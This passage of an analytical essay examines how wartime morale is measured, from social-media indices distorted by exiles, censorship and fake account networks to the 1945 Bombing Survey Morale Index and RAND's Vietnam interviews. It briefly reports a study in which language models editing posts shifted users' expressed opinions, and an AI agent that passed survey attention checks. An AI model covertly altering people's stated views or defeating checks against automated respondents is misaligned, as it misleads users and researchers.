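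They are right about rankings, which Bradley and colleagues also found much improved by May, but the evidence is against them on changes over time. The Facebook survey's overestimate grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as its reach. A ministry tracking morale wants to know how it changes over time. It might still learn from biased data which provinces are wavering, provided that people in every province have the same internet access and the same reasons to keep quiet, which is seldom true in a war.

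### Who goes missing in wartime

Governments often cut the internet during unrest, which removes most people from the data at once. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a report by a threat-intelligence company, notes that Iran's blackouts left significant gaps in what outsiders could learn from open sources. The posts that keep coming are a greater danger than these visible gaps, because they come from people who are not typical of the country or not in it.

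Suppose exiles hold a quarter of the accounts posting in a country's language, and 90 per cent of them want the government gone, as do 40 per cent of account holders inside the country. An index that combines the two groups would put support for removing the government at 52.5 per cent. The government then cuts the internet, and nine in ten of the domestic accounts stop posting. Exiles now make up 77 per cent of the accounts still posting, and the index jumps to 78 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. The analyst would see a surge of anger when one seems likely.

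Censorship usually pushes the figure the other way. If a censor deletes half of the critical posts, a true share of 40 per cent appears as 25 per cent. Measured opposition therefore falls when censorship tightens and rises when it slackens, even if opinion has not changed.

People also censor themselves. According to The Intercept's *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making* (2026), more than 7,000 protesters died in Iran in January 2026, and an index of discontent would have missed anyone who then stopped posting. Home Intelligence took silence on a subject to mean few complaints, which was fair for butter rationing in 1942 but is dangerous when a government has just shot demonstrators.

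*Silence and Noise* (2026) describes a survey that asked American social-media users how far their public posts differed from their private opinions on politics, religion and four other subjects. The answers could help an analyst adjust an index, but only where people will admit the difference to a stranger. Older methods also missed people, such as evacuees who had not come back when interviewers questioned residents of a bombed German city in 1945.

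### Fabricated crowds

Other accounts have no real person behind them. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a report for the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) documented a network they named PRISONBREAK, made up of more than 50 X accounts that posed as Iranians and urged a revolt. Its operators created the accounts in 2023 but made 99.5 per cent of their posts from January 2025 onwards.

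The name comes from the events of 23 June 2025, when Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. While the strikes were reportedly under way, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the bombing, which several news outlets took to be real. Other accounts claimed to have heard the explosions. After the strikes ended, the accounts called on people to go to the prison and free the inmates, and said the area was safe.

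The network's actions in the preceding days matter more for measuring public will. The network urged Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, then posted at least nine videos of people apparently doing so. The researchers traced some of these to unrelated accounts that had posted them days earlier, and found others in which someone had added the sound to different footage. An analyst looking for signs that Iranians were ready to act would have counted the videos as evidence of action, which usually deserves more trust than opinion.

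The Citizen Lab team has high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated. About half had registered with the same unidentified email domain, and the operators posted during office hours, mostly from X's desktop site. The team could not conclusively attribute the network, but thinks the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working under its close supervision. It rates the likelihood of American involvement as medium to high and that of any other government's involvement as low. The strongest evidence for Israel is that the video of the prison appeared during the raid.

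Few real users responded to most of the posts, although one call to go to the prison reached 46,000 views. Fifty accounts could distort an index that counts posts, views or reposts, especially for a single hashtag over a few hours, but they could hardly move one that counts each of several million authors once. Fittarelli and colleagues looked at 83 accounts that had reposted a message from a related pro-Israeli account. Of these, 70 appeared to be selling engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK.

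Iran's government has been creating the opposite impression. Recorded Future lists fabricated support for the regime among the falsehoods Iran used to project strength in 2026, and describes inauthentic accounts that spread such material automatically. Explosive Media, which makes anti-American videos, says it is independent, but one of its representatives confirmed to the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer. AI lets the group make a two-minute video in about a day. An analyst counting posts about Iran would therefore be counting two sets of faked opinion, and there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel out.

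### An agency that hears its own voice

People who fake public opinion may also measure it. *Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026), published in the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom, is an interview with "O.", the founder and former head of an influence branch that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, set up in 2021. O. says that an early step was creating an intelligence department to understand public moods and media trends in Iran. The department used social networks, other open sources and opinion polls conducted inside the country, and O. says they show "very significant growth" in the camp that opposes the regime.

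Ilnai also reports that the Mossad ran a "poison machine" of fictitious accounts to undermine the regime, worked with online influencers, some of them in Iran, and used AI to invent others. O. and the unnamed sources have an interest in making the branch look effective. Ilnai does not give the polls' questions or sample sizes. Neither Ilnai nor the Citizen Lab team says that the branch ran PRISONBREAK.

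If the account is accurate, the branch was measuring a signal that it was also producing. Suppose 10,000 accounts are discussing the government and 4,000 of them oppose it. An agency adds 500 fake opponents, who encourage 1,500 real ones to speak up after months of silence. The index, the share of accounts opposed, rises from 40 per cent to 50. If its analysts have clearance to see the list of fake accounts, the agency can remove them, but the index still reads 48 per cent. Removing them doesn't fully correct the index because the campaign has changed who speaks, and so the correlation in Meng's identity, without changing anyone's mind.

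An agency that wants an uprising may reasonably count those 1,500 people as a success, since speaking up is a step towards protest. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the same eight points as evidence that the country was already turning against its rulers, and then to plan a war around that reading. There is no public evidence that the Mossad made this mistake, and its polls would have given it a separate check. But Israel Hayom (2026) reported in June that Mossad officials had expected a mass uprising, driven mainly by economic distress and partly by the influence infrastructure they had built. According to The Intercept, no major protests took place in any Iranian city during the war.

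An agency is likely to hear most from the people it already talks to. The protests that did break out, in December 2025, began in Tehran's bazaar, and Ilnai writes that they surprised the Mossad. A source told him that the branch had been working on young people and supporters of the exiled crown prince, Reza Pahlavi, and had no connection to the bazaar, which the source called the regime's base.

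Home Intelligence had a milder version of this problem, since it belonged to the ministry whose propaganda it was testing. But its observers could usually distinguish the ministry's posters from people's own conversations, and the ministry did not send actors into pubs to be overheard.

### Opinions that a machine helped to write

Real people's posts are also becoming less reliable as evidence, because many people use software to polish them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested subjects and asked them to draft or improve social-media posts while keeping the author's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Models from all five families shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control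 and against atheism.

The main analysis used only posts that stayed on the author's side of the question, so it measured opinions getting stronger or weaker. An index that counts posts for and against would miss most of that change, while one that averages strength of feeling would record it. Human readers would not catch the change, because the edited post does express the stronger opinion.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people read each other's edited posts. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and the opinions in their neighbours' posts. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion *x* into

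*m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·*ν*

where *ν* is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and *m* is how much of the author's own view survives the edit. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50, with *λ* = 0.3, *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.8. A single edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53. After many rounds, people's real opinions settle at about 0.56 and their posts at about 0.58. A three-point nudge has become an eight-point shift in what an analyst would read, of which six points are a real change of mind.

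These numbers are only an illustration, and none of the topics tested was a war. The mechanism matters for a wartime index mainly because one company's model may edit posts on every side, so its errors would all skew the index in the same direction instead of averaging out.

Surveys have a similar problem when anyone can answer them online. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI agent he had built passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. In a close online poll of 1,500 people that splits 765 to 735, 31 added fake answers for the smaller side would reverse the majority. Polls by telephone or in person, such as those that KIIS conducts in Ukraine, are harder to flood with fake answers, and so are panels like Ipsos's, which people can join only through an invitation sent to a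 real address.

### Calibration and filtering

The best way to correct for missing people is to calibrate the posts against a probability survey. In the country where 28 per cent of authors want talks, a good poll the same month finds 40 per cent, so people who want talks are 7/12 as likely to post as others. The next month, 35 per cent of authors want talks. Dividing the odds, 35 to 65, by 7/12 gives an estimate of 48 per cent, weeks before the next poll.

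The estimate is accurate only while the ratio stays the same. If a wave of arrests has meanwhile cut the posting rate of people who want talks from 7 per cent to 5, the true figure is 56 per cent and the calibrated index is eight points too low. Calibration therefore works best in quiet months, and an analyst needs a new poll after each shock, when polling is hardest. Any error in the poll also carries over to the index.

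American pollsters have used the same remedy in easier conditions. After June 2021 one panel weighted its COVID surveys to match the official vaccination count, which by design removes the error on that question but does not guarantee accuracy on the others. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a poll on the 2024 presidential election, notes that weights based on the election result correct the bias only after the election. People planning a campaign need estimates before they have an equivalent result.

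Language models can make better use of a poor sample than standard statistical methods can. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) trained small models on parts of a German election survey and had them predict the votes of other respondents. When the training data came only from students, or only from the state of Thuringia, the two larger of their three main models came closer to the true vote shares than the statistical methods did. They lost that advantage when the data came only from unemployed people, who made up 2 per cent of the sample. Germans write a great deal about their politics, so the models had plenty of background knowledge to fill the gaps. The researchers knew that the method had failed with the unemployed sample only because they could check the results against a real survey.

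Filters for fake accounts rely on signs like those that exposed PRISONBREAK, so they catch clumsy networks but also real people who are afraid to be identified. Of the 53 accounts whose profile pictures the Citizen Lab team examined, 30 hid the face, which is a sensible precaution for real Iranian dissidents too. Suppose a filter removes every fake account, but also 20 per cent of a government's real critics, who tend to use new and anonymous accounts, and 5 per cent of everyone else. If critics were 40 per cent of the real users, they would be about 36 per cent of those left in the sample.

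Where no trustworthy survey exists, Meng suggests taking plausible values for the bias from similar data, such as earlier elections. A country at war under censorship has few close parallels, so it is more honest to try a wide range of values. If people who want talks post anywhere between half as often and twice as often as others, a reading of 28 per cent could mean a true share anywhere from 16 to 44 per cent. Collecting ten times as many posts from the same kinds of people would not narrow that range.

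## Interviews after defeat: the Morale Index of 1945

In June and July 1945, weeks after Germany surrendered, American researchers ran a probability survey there, something a government can seldom do in an enemy country during a war. They worked for the Morale Division of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey under the psychologist Rensis Likert, after whom the Likert scale is named. The division wanted to know whether bombing had lowered morale and which kinds of bombing had lowered it most.

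### Choosing the people and the questions

The researchers used air force records of the bomb tonnage dropped on each town in the American, British and French zones. They grouped the towns by tonnage, size, region and the timing of raids, then drew one town from each group, usually at random, for a total of 34. In each town they took names from ration-card lists or a register of residents, and matched the sample to the town's proportions of men and women and of age groups. They left out anyone under 16 or over 70, and men who had been in the armed forces during the heaviest bombing. They could not work in the Soviet zone. Within those limits, the 3,711 people they interviewed were a far better cross-section of the population than Home Intelligence or the SD had.

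The division used two questionnaires. Every third person chosen in a bombed town answered schedule A, which was mostly about air raids from its sixth question on. Everyone else answered schedule B, which covered the war in general and came to air raids only at question 33 of 42, so that people would not guess the purpose of the interview.

Interviewers asked broad questions and let people talk, and coders sorted the answers into categories afterwards, so much depended on the coders' judgment. A 25-year-old housewife from Duisburg, asked whether the raids had ever made her not want to go on with the war, replied that people had to go on whether they wanted to or not, though she was often tired of it. The coders had a category for answers like hers, "But nothing we could do about it". Answers in that category made up 15 of the 60 per cent whom the Survey counted as war-weary because of bombing.

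### From answers to a score

The Bombing Survey produced two overall measures of morale. For the simpler one, psychologists and social scientists read 500 of the schedule B interviews in full and judged each person's morale. They rated 32 per cent of Germans as having high morale at the start of the war and 6 per cent at the end.

To build the Morale Index, the researchers picked out 40 answers on schedule A, and a separate set on schedule B, as signs of high or low morale. The answers covered matters such as fear during raids, war-weariness, willingness to surrender and confidence in the leadership. The researchers gave each answer a weight, added up the weights for each person, and sorted the totals into six levels, from "very low" to "very high".

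The chapter that introduces the index gives neither the weights nor the cut-off for high morale, but its results suggest the cut-off was low. By the index, between 42 and 56 per cent of people had high morale, depending on how heavily their town had been bombed, while the expert readers found high morale in only 6 per cent by the war's end. Both can be right, since the index drew on answers about the whole war, but "high morale" plainly meant different things in the two measures.

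The index also combined people's emotional reactions to raids with their attitudes to the war, which the Survey's own analysis had found to be separate. Of 36 statistical comparisons between the two, only three showed any relationship, about what chance would produce. People who had been terrified were no more willing to surrender than people who had stayed calm. Combining the two gives the same middling score to a frightened person who wanted to fight on and a calm one who wanted to stop.

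### Morale and the weight of bombs

The researchers then grouped the towns by total tonnage. The lightly bombed towns had received about 500 tons each on average, the medium group about 6,000 and the heavily bombed group about 30,000. These are the results from schedule B, which alone covered unbombed towns:

| | Unbombed | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High morale on the index | 56% | 51% | 42% | 44% |
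| Willing to surrender unconditionally | 51% | 54% | 59% | 59% |
| Believed the leaders wanted what was best for them | 62% | 52% | 44% | 48% |
| News of raids elsewhere weakened their will to go on | 71% | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| Listened to Allied radio | 27% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Average days off work in 1944 | 17 | 22 | 21 | 24 |

Morale was lower in bombed towns on every measure, but the extra 24,000 tons dropped on the heavy group compared with the medium group seem to have lowered it almost no further. The Survey called this the diminishing return from heavy bombing and, on that basis, advised spreading the bombs more widely.

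The table clearly shows the effect levelling off under heavy bombing, but the advice depends on the effect of light bombing, where the evidence is weaker. Trust in the leaders and radio listening changed most between no bombing and light bombing, whereas the index itself and willingness to surrender changed more between light and medium bombing. The light group also consisted of only about 280 people from a handful of towns. Even if they had been a simple random sample, the margin of error on a comparison with the unbombed group would be about seven points, which is larger than the gaps of five points on the index and three on surrender.

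The heavily bombed towns were also larger. They included Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, while the unbombed towns were small and included two farming villages. Politics mattered more than either bombing or town size. In unbombed towns, people whom interviewers rated as convinced Nazis had a median score of 38.8 on the index. Non-Nazis had a median of 29.0 in unbombed towns and 26.5 in heavily bombed ones. By that measure, being a Nazi made about four times as much difference as living in a town hit by 30,000 tons of bombs. However, interviewers based the rating on the same conversation that produced the score, so the comparison is partly circular.

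The strangest result came when the researchers asked what had first made people believe that Germany would lose, and worked out when half of each group had reached that view. The date was 15 October 1942 in the unbombed towns, 1 August 1942 in both the lightly and the heavily bombed ones, and 1 April 1942 in the medium group. The Survey treated this as another case of diminishing returns, but most of the bombs fell after January 1944, and some medium towns had hardly been bombed by 1942. Freiburg's great raid, for example, came in November 1944. Later bombing cannot have caused the difference, so either the towns already differed or people misremembered. Either explanation could also account for some of the other gaps in the table.

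### Three explanations for the levelling-off

The Survey considered three reasons why the heaviest bombing did no further harm to morale. One was that people with the lowest morale had left. Nearly five million Germans moved because of air raids, and the researchers thought those who left the worst-hit cities were often those who had suffered most. Interviewers could not reach people who had gone to the Soviet zone, and they could interview others only where they had settled.

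Some invented figures show how strong this effect could be. Suppose heavy bombing cut the share of a city's inhabitants with high morale from 42 per cent to 36. A quarter of the inhabitants then left, and only 12 per cent of those who left had high morale. Among the people who stayed, the share would be 44 per cent. An interviewer would find morale slightly better than in a city with a fifth of the bombs, although among all the original inhabitants it was six points worse.

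The researchers tested a related possibility, that the extra bombs had not hurt many more people. Death or injury in the family was the best predictor of low morale. About 59 per cent of people who had escaped personal harm scored high on the index, against about 35 per cent of the worst affected. Yet serious personal harm had reached 67 per cent of people in the medium towns and only 72 per cent in the heavy towns, which received five times the tonnage. When the researchers compared people who had suffered equally, morale levelled off on 85 per cent of the measures among those who had suffered little, but on only 60 per cent among those who had suffered most. So personal harm explains part of the levelling-off.

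The second explanation was apathy. In the most heavily bombed towns, 12 per cent of people reported apathy or fatigue, a higher share than elsewhere. Reports from several cities described people too busy finding food and shelter to think about politics. In Hannover, former members of the underground complained that the raids had left nobody with the energy to prepare a revolution. Exhausted people who have stopped criticising the government give fewer of the answers that an index counts as low morale. The Survey said that in a police state such apathy might count as good morale, because apathetic people are easier to control. It admitted that it had too few measures of apathy to be sure.

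The third explanation was that heavy bombing made people angry with the Allies and so more determined to resist. The researchers rejected this because about 36 per cent of people in heavily bombed towns blamed the Allies for the raids, compared with 37 per cent in towns with no raids. That is reasonable evidence, although Germans had good reason to play down their anger in front of Allied interviewers.

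The advice depends on which explanation is right. If people had become apathetic, heavy bombing did stop lowering morale, at least as the index defined it. If evacuees were missing from the sample, heavy bombing kept lowering morale and the Survey failed to measure the decline.

### What people remembered and what they would say

Comparing the two questionnaires helps show how the questions affected the answers. On schedule B, when people said why they had come to think the war was lost, 48 per cent named military reverses, 24 per cent Allied superiority and 15 per cent air raids. On schedule A, after more than thirty questions that were mostly about bombing, interviewers asked whether people's opinions of the war had changed when the raids did not stop, and 43 per cent said that they had lost hope of victory. The two questions were worded differently, so their order does not explain the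 whole gap, but an analyst with only schedule A would have made bombing look like a far more important cause of defeatism.

The two sets of answers also conflict. According to schedule B, 77 per cent of Germans had given up on victory by January 1944. The later, much heavier raids could therefore have destroyed the hope of at most 23 per cent, but 43 per cent on schedule A said that raids had destroyed theirs. The Survey noticed this and replied that many heavy raids had come before 1944, that the questions on schedule A led people to talk about raids, and that someone can lose hope more than once. The last point is sensible, but it makes "lost hope" a poor measure.

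Hindsight probably accounts for some of the early dates, since people who have just lost a war have reason to remember expecting defeat. According to the schedule B answers, 38 per cent of Germans had given up on victory before January 1942, when German armies held most of Europe.

The Germans interviewed may also have wanted to please their interviewers. Both questionnaires opened by asking how people were faring under the occupation. Teachers, ration officials and policemen made the appointments, and some interviewers were army interrogators. The Survey accepted that Germans might exaggerate their war-weariness to Americans, but argued that this would affect bombed and unbombed towns alike, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the percentages themselves. As with Home Intelligence's weekly reports, the comparisons are valid only if the error stays constant.

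Attitudes seem to have changed while the interviews were under way. In June, 85 per cent of those interviewed had a favourable view of the occupation, but in July only 58 per cent did. Relief that the bombing had stopped was the main reason for 24 per cent in June and 12 per cent in July. Interviewing teams moved from town to town, so a town's answers depended partly on when the team arrived.

### Why low morale did not become resistance

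The Bombing Survey thought terror and propaganda had done most to keep low morale from becoming open resistance. An illustration in its report, reproduced in Airminded's *How to break morale and how to forget a war*, shows Allied bombs opposed by four German countermeasures: propaganda, air-raid protection, relief and evacuation, and "police control & terror".

The regime's own officials also saw a gap between mood and conduct. Their morale reports separated *Stimmung*, how people felt, from *Haltung*, how they behaved, and regularly found *Stimmung* poor and *Haltung* satisfactory. In March 1944 a security-service report attributed the good behaviour mainly to pressure from the authorities, which left people no alternative. When interviewers asked a 21-year-old stenographer at an aircraft factory in Bremen how much time she had taken off on her own account, she said she had not dared. Once,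 when she was ill at home, the company sent someone who made her get up and see a doctor to prove it. She did miss five days to repair her home after raids, so her absences are weak evidence of her attitude to the war.

The evidence for the Survey's explanation is good but indirect. The documents show that officials believed fear was effective, and the courts passed more death sentences each year. But the researchers had no comparable population that endured the same bombing without the Gestapo, so they could not measure how much of the calm came from terror and how much from habit, patriotism or fear of the Russians.

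### The advice that came too late

The Survey's boldest claim was that research like this might have proved crucial during the war. The researchers had some grounds for saying such research was feasible in wartime. They had analysed 2,200 captured German letters, questioned Frenchmen who escaped from Germany in late 1944, and collected questionnaires from more than 2,200 foreign workers who had lived through the raids. These sources agreed with the interviews on many points. The letters also avoided hindsight, since people wrote them during the bombing.

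It is less clear what the Allies would have gained. The 30,000 tons dropped on an average heavily bombed city would have supplied light raids on sixty towns. Going by the table, those raids might have lowered the share of people with high morale in each town by about five points, if the difference was real and also held in other kinds of towns. But 88 per cent of people in unbombed towns already named bombing as the hardest thing civilians had to bear, so bombing had already had much of its effect there. The Survey itself reported that low morale did little harm to the war effort until Germany's armies were collapsing. The claim that a better-informed campaign might have been decisive came from a team whose profession was measuring attitudes, and it assumes that lower morale would have led to action, which the Survey never showed.

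The Survey's independence is disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* quotes an instruction to seek the truth without "any preconceived theories or dogmas". The historian Gian Gentile argued in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001) that the Survey fell short of this, because air force leaders helped frame its questions and its civilian staff largely adopted American assumptions about how bombing wins wars. His criticism fits the morale report in one respect, since its researchers examined at length which pattern of bombing lowered morale most but gave much less attention to whether morale was worth targeting.

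### Checking against the courts

Court records offer evidence of people's behaviour that does not depend on what they told American interviewers in 1945. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) draws on the trials of almost 2,000 people accused of treason before the People's Court, the Nazi regime's political court, in 1943 and 1944. The charges ranged from defeatist remarks and leaflets to plots to kill Hitler. The paper compares when and where each act of resistance began with the bombing of 936 towns.

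A simple comparison would have the same weakness as the Survey's table, since the Allies did not choose their targets at random. Adena and colleagues therefore looked for differences in bombing that had nothing to do with the towns themselves. They used two:

- The main American bomber could not carry a full load much further than 985 kilometres from its bases in eastern England. Towns just inside that limit and just outside it were otherwise similar, but those inside received many more bombs. They also had more resistance.
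- Strong winds shortened the bombers' range, so on windy days crews tended to attack nearer targets. This made some towns' bombing heavier in some months than in others, purely because of the weather.

Doubling the tonnage raised new resistance cases by about 12 per cent under the first method and 4.8 per cent under the second. It seems unlikely that the increase arose because police looked harder for traitors after a raid. The researchers dated each case to the month the resistance began, and only one in eight led to an arrest in that same month. Allowing for the number of arrests hardly changed the result.

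They also found an effect on 352 of Germany's most successful fighter pilots, who had strong reasons to support the regime. These pilots shot down 1.9 aircraft a month on average. After the first raid on a pilot's home town, his monthly total fell by about 0.4 to 0.6.

Historians have mostly judged the bombing of morale a failure, because weapons production rose until late 1944 and no mass revolt took place. VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*, a short summary of the research, contrasts its findings with that view. The two can be reconciled, because the accused numbered about 80 a month in a country of some 70 million, so a rise of 4.8 per cent would mean roughly four more people a month. This is good evidence that bombing lowered support for the regime and that the regime could contain the result.

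The trial data can't settle whether heavy bombing has diminishing returns, because Adena and colleagues built a levelling-off into their model. They assumed that each doubling of tonnage has the same proportional effect, so going from 500 tons to 1,000 counts for as much as going from 15,000 to 30,000. Their raw figures show markedly more resistance in the most heavily bombed towns than in lightly bombed ones, which the Morale Index would not lead us to expect, but big cities may have had more resistance anyway.

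Court records have biases too. *Bad news from the front and from above*, another study of Nazi treason trials, found that courts were more likely to sentence defendants to death in weeks when bombing and military deaths were heavier. If bad news made judges harsher, it may also have changed which cases police and prosecutors pursued.

### The same method in Japan

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey repeated the exercise in Japan after the surrender and reported the results in *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947). People named air raids as the most important single reason for doubting victory and for not wanting to go on. But the researchers found only small, though consistent, differences between people who had been bombed and people who had not. They thought that defeats and food shortages had worn down morale everywhere, and that the effects of bombing had spread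 to people who never saw a raid. As in Germany, discontent did not become revolt. People looked for individual ways out, and more than 8.5 million left the cities.

Absence from work was again a poor guide to morale. Workers with the highest morale missed the fewest days, but among everyone else the researchers found no relationship between morale and absence. They concluded that the raids had mainly reduced people's capacity to work, because factories and transport no longer functioned.

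The Japanese study also allows a rare check of the interviews against outside figures. From what people said about their families, the Survey estimated that bombing had killed about 900,000 civilians and injured 1.3 million. Corrected official Japanese sources gave about 330,000 killed and 475,000 injured. The interview estimates were nearly three times the official figures, even though deaths and injuries are much easier to define than morale. In Germany the same approach had given 305,000 dead, in line with other estimates at the time. Nobody could have told from the interviews alone that the method had worked well in Germany and badly in Japan.

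### Weights, then and now

The German table shows how much a composite index can depend on its weights. A simple index could combine just two signs of high morale, believing in the leaders and not listening to Allied radio. If the two count equally, lightly bombed towns score 57 and medium-bombed towns 54.5, so morale appears lower where bombing was heavier. If belief in the leaders counts for a tenth and radio for the rest, the scores are 61 and 63, and the medium-bombed towns appear to have the higher morale. The real index had many more items, which makes it less sensitive to the weights, but readers can't tell how much less without knowing them.

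An AI index that combines the stance of posts, internet searches, absences from work and a language model's reading of interviews has the same problem. If its designers choose the weights, the index reflects their opinion of what morale is, as Likert's did. If a model learns the weights, it must be trained on a known outcome, and training it on survey answers would teach it to reproduce what people were willing to tell an interviewer. The language model would do much the same work as the experts who read 500 interviews whole, and agreement with them would show only that it rated morale by their standard.

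Adena and colleagues found and digitised the individual returns from the 1945 interviews, so a researcher could now recompute the index with thousands of different sets of weights and see whether the levelling-off still appears. The makers of an AI index could publish the same test with their figure. It would show how much the result depends on their choices, but not whether any version was right.

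Testing whether an index measures morale requires an outcome that somebody else has recorded. Germany surrendered as a whole, with enemy armies on its soil, so the surrender could not show which of the 34 towns had the lowest morale. The error in the Japanese casualty estimate was found because officials had counted the dead separately. No one keeps a separate count of morale, so the designers of an index would have to choose in advance some recorded behaviour, such as desertions or acts of sabotage, that the index should predict town by town.

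## Asking people who are afraid, and simulating people who were not asked

When Likert's team reached the German towns in June 1945, the Gestapo had been gone for a few weeks. But most people whose will a government wants to measure in wartime still live under someone who could punish them for the wrong answer, and some live under two such powers. Researchers have tried disguising the interview and designing questions whose answers don't reveal what any one person thinks. Recently, some have asked a language model instead.

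### What a frightened answer is evidence of

The economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification and developed its theory, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, a person deciding what to say in public considers whether the statement will help bring about what they want, how others will reward or punish them for it, and how uncomfortable it is to pretend. One person's answer to an interviewer almost never changes a policy, so a survey respondent weighs the punishment for an honest answer against the discomfort of pretending. Two neighbours with the same opinion may answer differently because one has a cousin in prison and is more afraid of punishment.

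Let *q* be the share of people who privately oppose the government, and *h* the share of those opponents who admit it to an interviewer. If nobody pretends to be an opponent, then

stated opposition = *q* × *h*

A reading of 20 per cent fits a fairly contented country (*q* = 25 per cent, *h* = 80 per cent) and a frightened one (*q* = 80 per cent, *h* = 25 per cent) equally well. If the reading rises to 30 per cent next month, people may be angrier or less afraid. More interviews of the same kind will not distinguish between these explanations.

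A second survey that protects people better can show how many hide their opposition. If 20 per cent admit to opposition when asked directly and 50 per cent admit to it when protected, then about three in five opponents hid their view in the direct survey, and the gap between the surveys measures the threat. Villagers in South Vietnam often had reason to fear both the government and the guerrillas, so *h*, the share of opponents who hide their view, also depended on which side villagers thought the interviewer came from.

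### The same prisoners, two conclusions

Between August 1964 and December 1968 the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Pentagon, conducted about 2,400 interviews with Vietnamese who had firsthand knowledge of the Viet Cong or the North Vietnamese army. Many were prisoners or defectors. The transcripts fill some 62,000 pages. The historian David Hunt writes that the interviews were meant to explore the strengths and weaknesses of the communist side.

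RAND's first report drew mainly on 145 interviews from the second half of 1964. Its researchers briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department on a preliminary analysis, describing the enemy as committed and cohesive. Leon Gouré then took over the project in Vietnam and wrote a new questionnaire. His reports focused on the effects of American and South Vietnamese firepower. In *Some Impressions of Viet Cong Vulnerabilities*, for example, Gouré and Thomson (1965) looked for weaknesses that the growing military effort had created. According to *Could one man have shortened the Vietnam War?*, an essay by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, Gouré told one group of senior officers after another that the Viet Cong were demoralised and that a little more bombing would finish them.

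Konrad Kellen, a RAND consultant who had worked in wartime intelligence and at Radio Free Europe, disagreed. *A Profile of the PAVN Soldier in South Vietnam* (Kellen, 1966) draws on interviews with forty northerners, 32 of them captured and eight defectors. Each interview lasted between three and ten hours and used Gouré's questionnaire as a guide. Many of the men had expected to find the South almost entirely liberated. Instead they camped in the jungle among people who did not welcome them, and they became less confident of an early victory. They still kept fighting "tenaciously", partly because they believed in the mission and partly because three-man cells and self-criticism sessions let the soldiers watch one another.

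In 1966 Kellen still believed that clever propaganda might work on such men. By 1970, after reading interviews from late 1968 and early 1969, he had concluded that nothing the Americans had tried had weakened their motivation much. Kellen and Gouré also differed in outlook. In a recording played in Gladwell's podcast episode *Saigon, 1965*, Kellen calls Gouré "extremely partisan" for the South.

One interview in Gladwell's essay shows how the same transcript could support both men's conclusions. Early on, the interviewer asked a Viet Cong captain whether his side could win the war, and he said no. Much later, the interviewer asked whether the Americans could win, and he said no again. An analyst who tallied only the first answer would have counted him as a defeatist. Kellen read both answers and concluded that the captain did not expect to win but intended to keep fighting.

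The disagreement was also about what to look for. A soldier can suffer badly under bombing and still refuse to give up, just as terrified Germans were no more ready to surrender than calm ones. Gouré had good evidence of suffering, but the decision to bomb more depended on whether suffering led people to give up.

The sample favoured Gouré's conclusion. Everyone in it had either defected or been captured, and the defectors were plainly not the most determined. Prisoners also had a reason to tell their captors what they wanted to hear. In another RAND study, a University of Chicago political scientist warned that detention was sure to influence prisoners' answers. Finding resolve in such a group is therefore stronger evidence than finding despair. Kellen did not test for honesty. He relied on the "undefinable yet unmistakable air of genuineness" in the transcripts, and on the fact that the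 Viet Cong put few restrictions on what a captured soldier could say.

Counting defectors would not have solved the problem, because fear kept people from acting as well as from speaking. Gouré (1968), in *Inducements and Deterrents to Defection*, studied 125 people who had left the Viet Cong and found that Viet Cong surveillance, and fear of what the Saigon government would do to them, had delayed their defection. Some of their comrades presumably wanted to leave but never managed to.

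A language model could now read all 62,000 pages in a day. The most useful approach would be to have several models and several people judge separately whether each man would fight on, without showing them the sponsor's question, and to publish how often they agreed. RAND acknowledged only in 1975, in a foreword to the declassified reports, that its researchers had disagreed in ways that had "totally different implications" for American operations. Publishing a rate of agreement might have alerted the generals to this ten years earlier, though it would not have made the prisoners more typical or more candid.

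### Conversations with a hidden questionnaire

The Pacification Attitude Analysis System surveyed villagers who were still living between the two sides. CORDS, the agency that ran the American part of pacification, designed it with a council of the South Vietnamese government. It produced monthly figures from January 1970. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the Pentagon analysts' reports on it.

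Teams of three South Vietnamese interviewers went to assigned hamlets. They had memorised the questions and used various cover stories to avoid looking like government agents. They chose people who fitted set criteria, struck up a conversation and worked the questions into it. Immediately afterwards, they matched each person's remarks to a fixed list of possible answers. The teams interviewed about 3,000 people a month across 30 to 33 provinces, roughly a thousand each on security, politics and economic development.

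These are some of the results for 1970, as percentages of the people asked:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security better than last month | 43 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Security worse than last month | 12 | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Local militia (Popular Forces) effective | 49 | 47 | 63 | 74 |
| National Police effective | 11 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| People share responsibility for security with the government | 59 | 67 | 78 | 78 |

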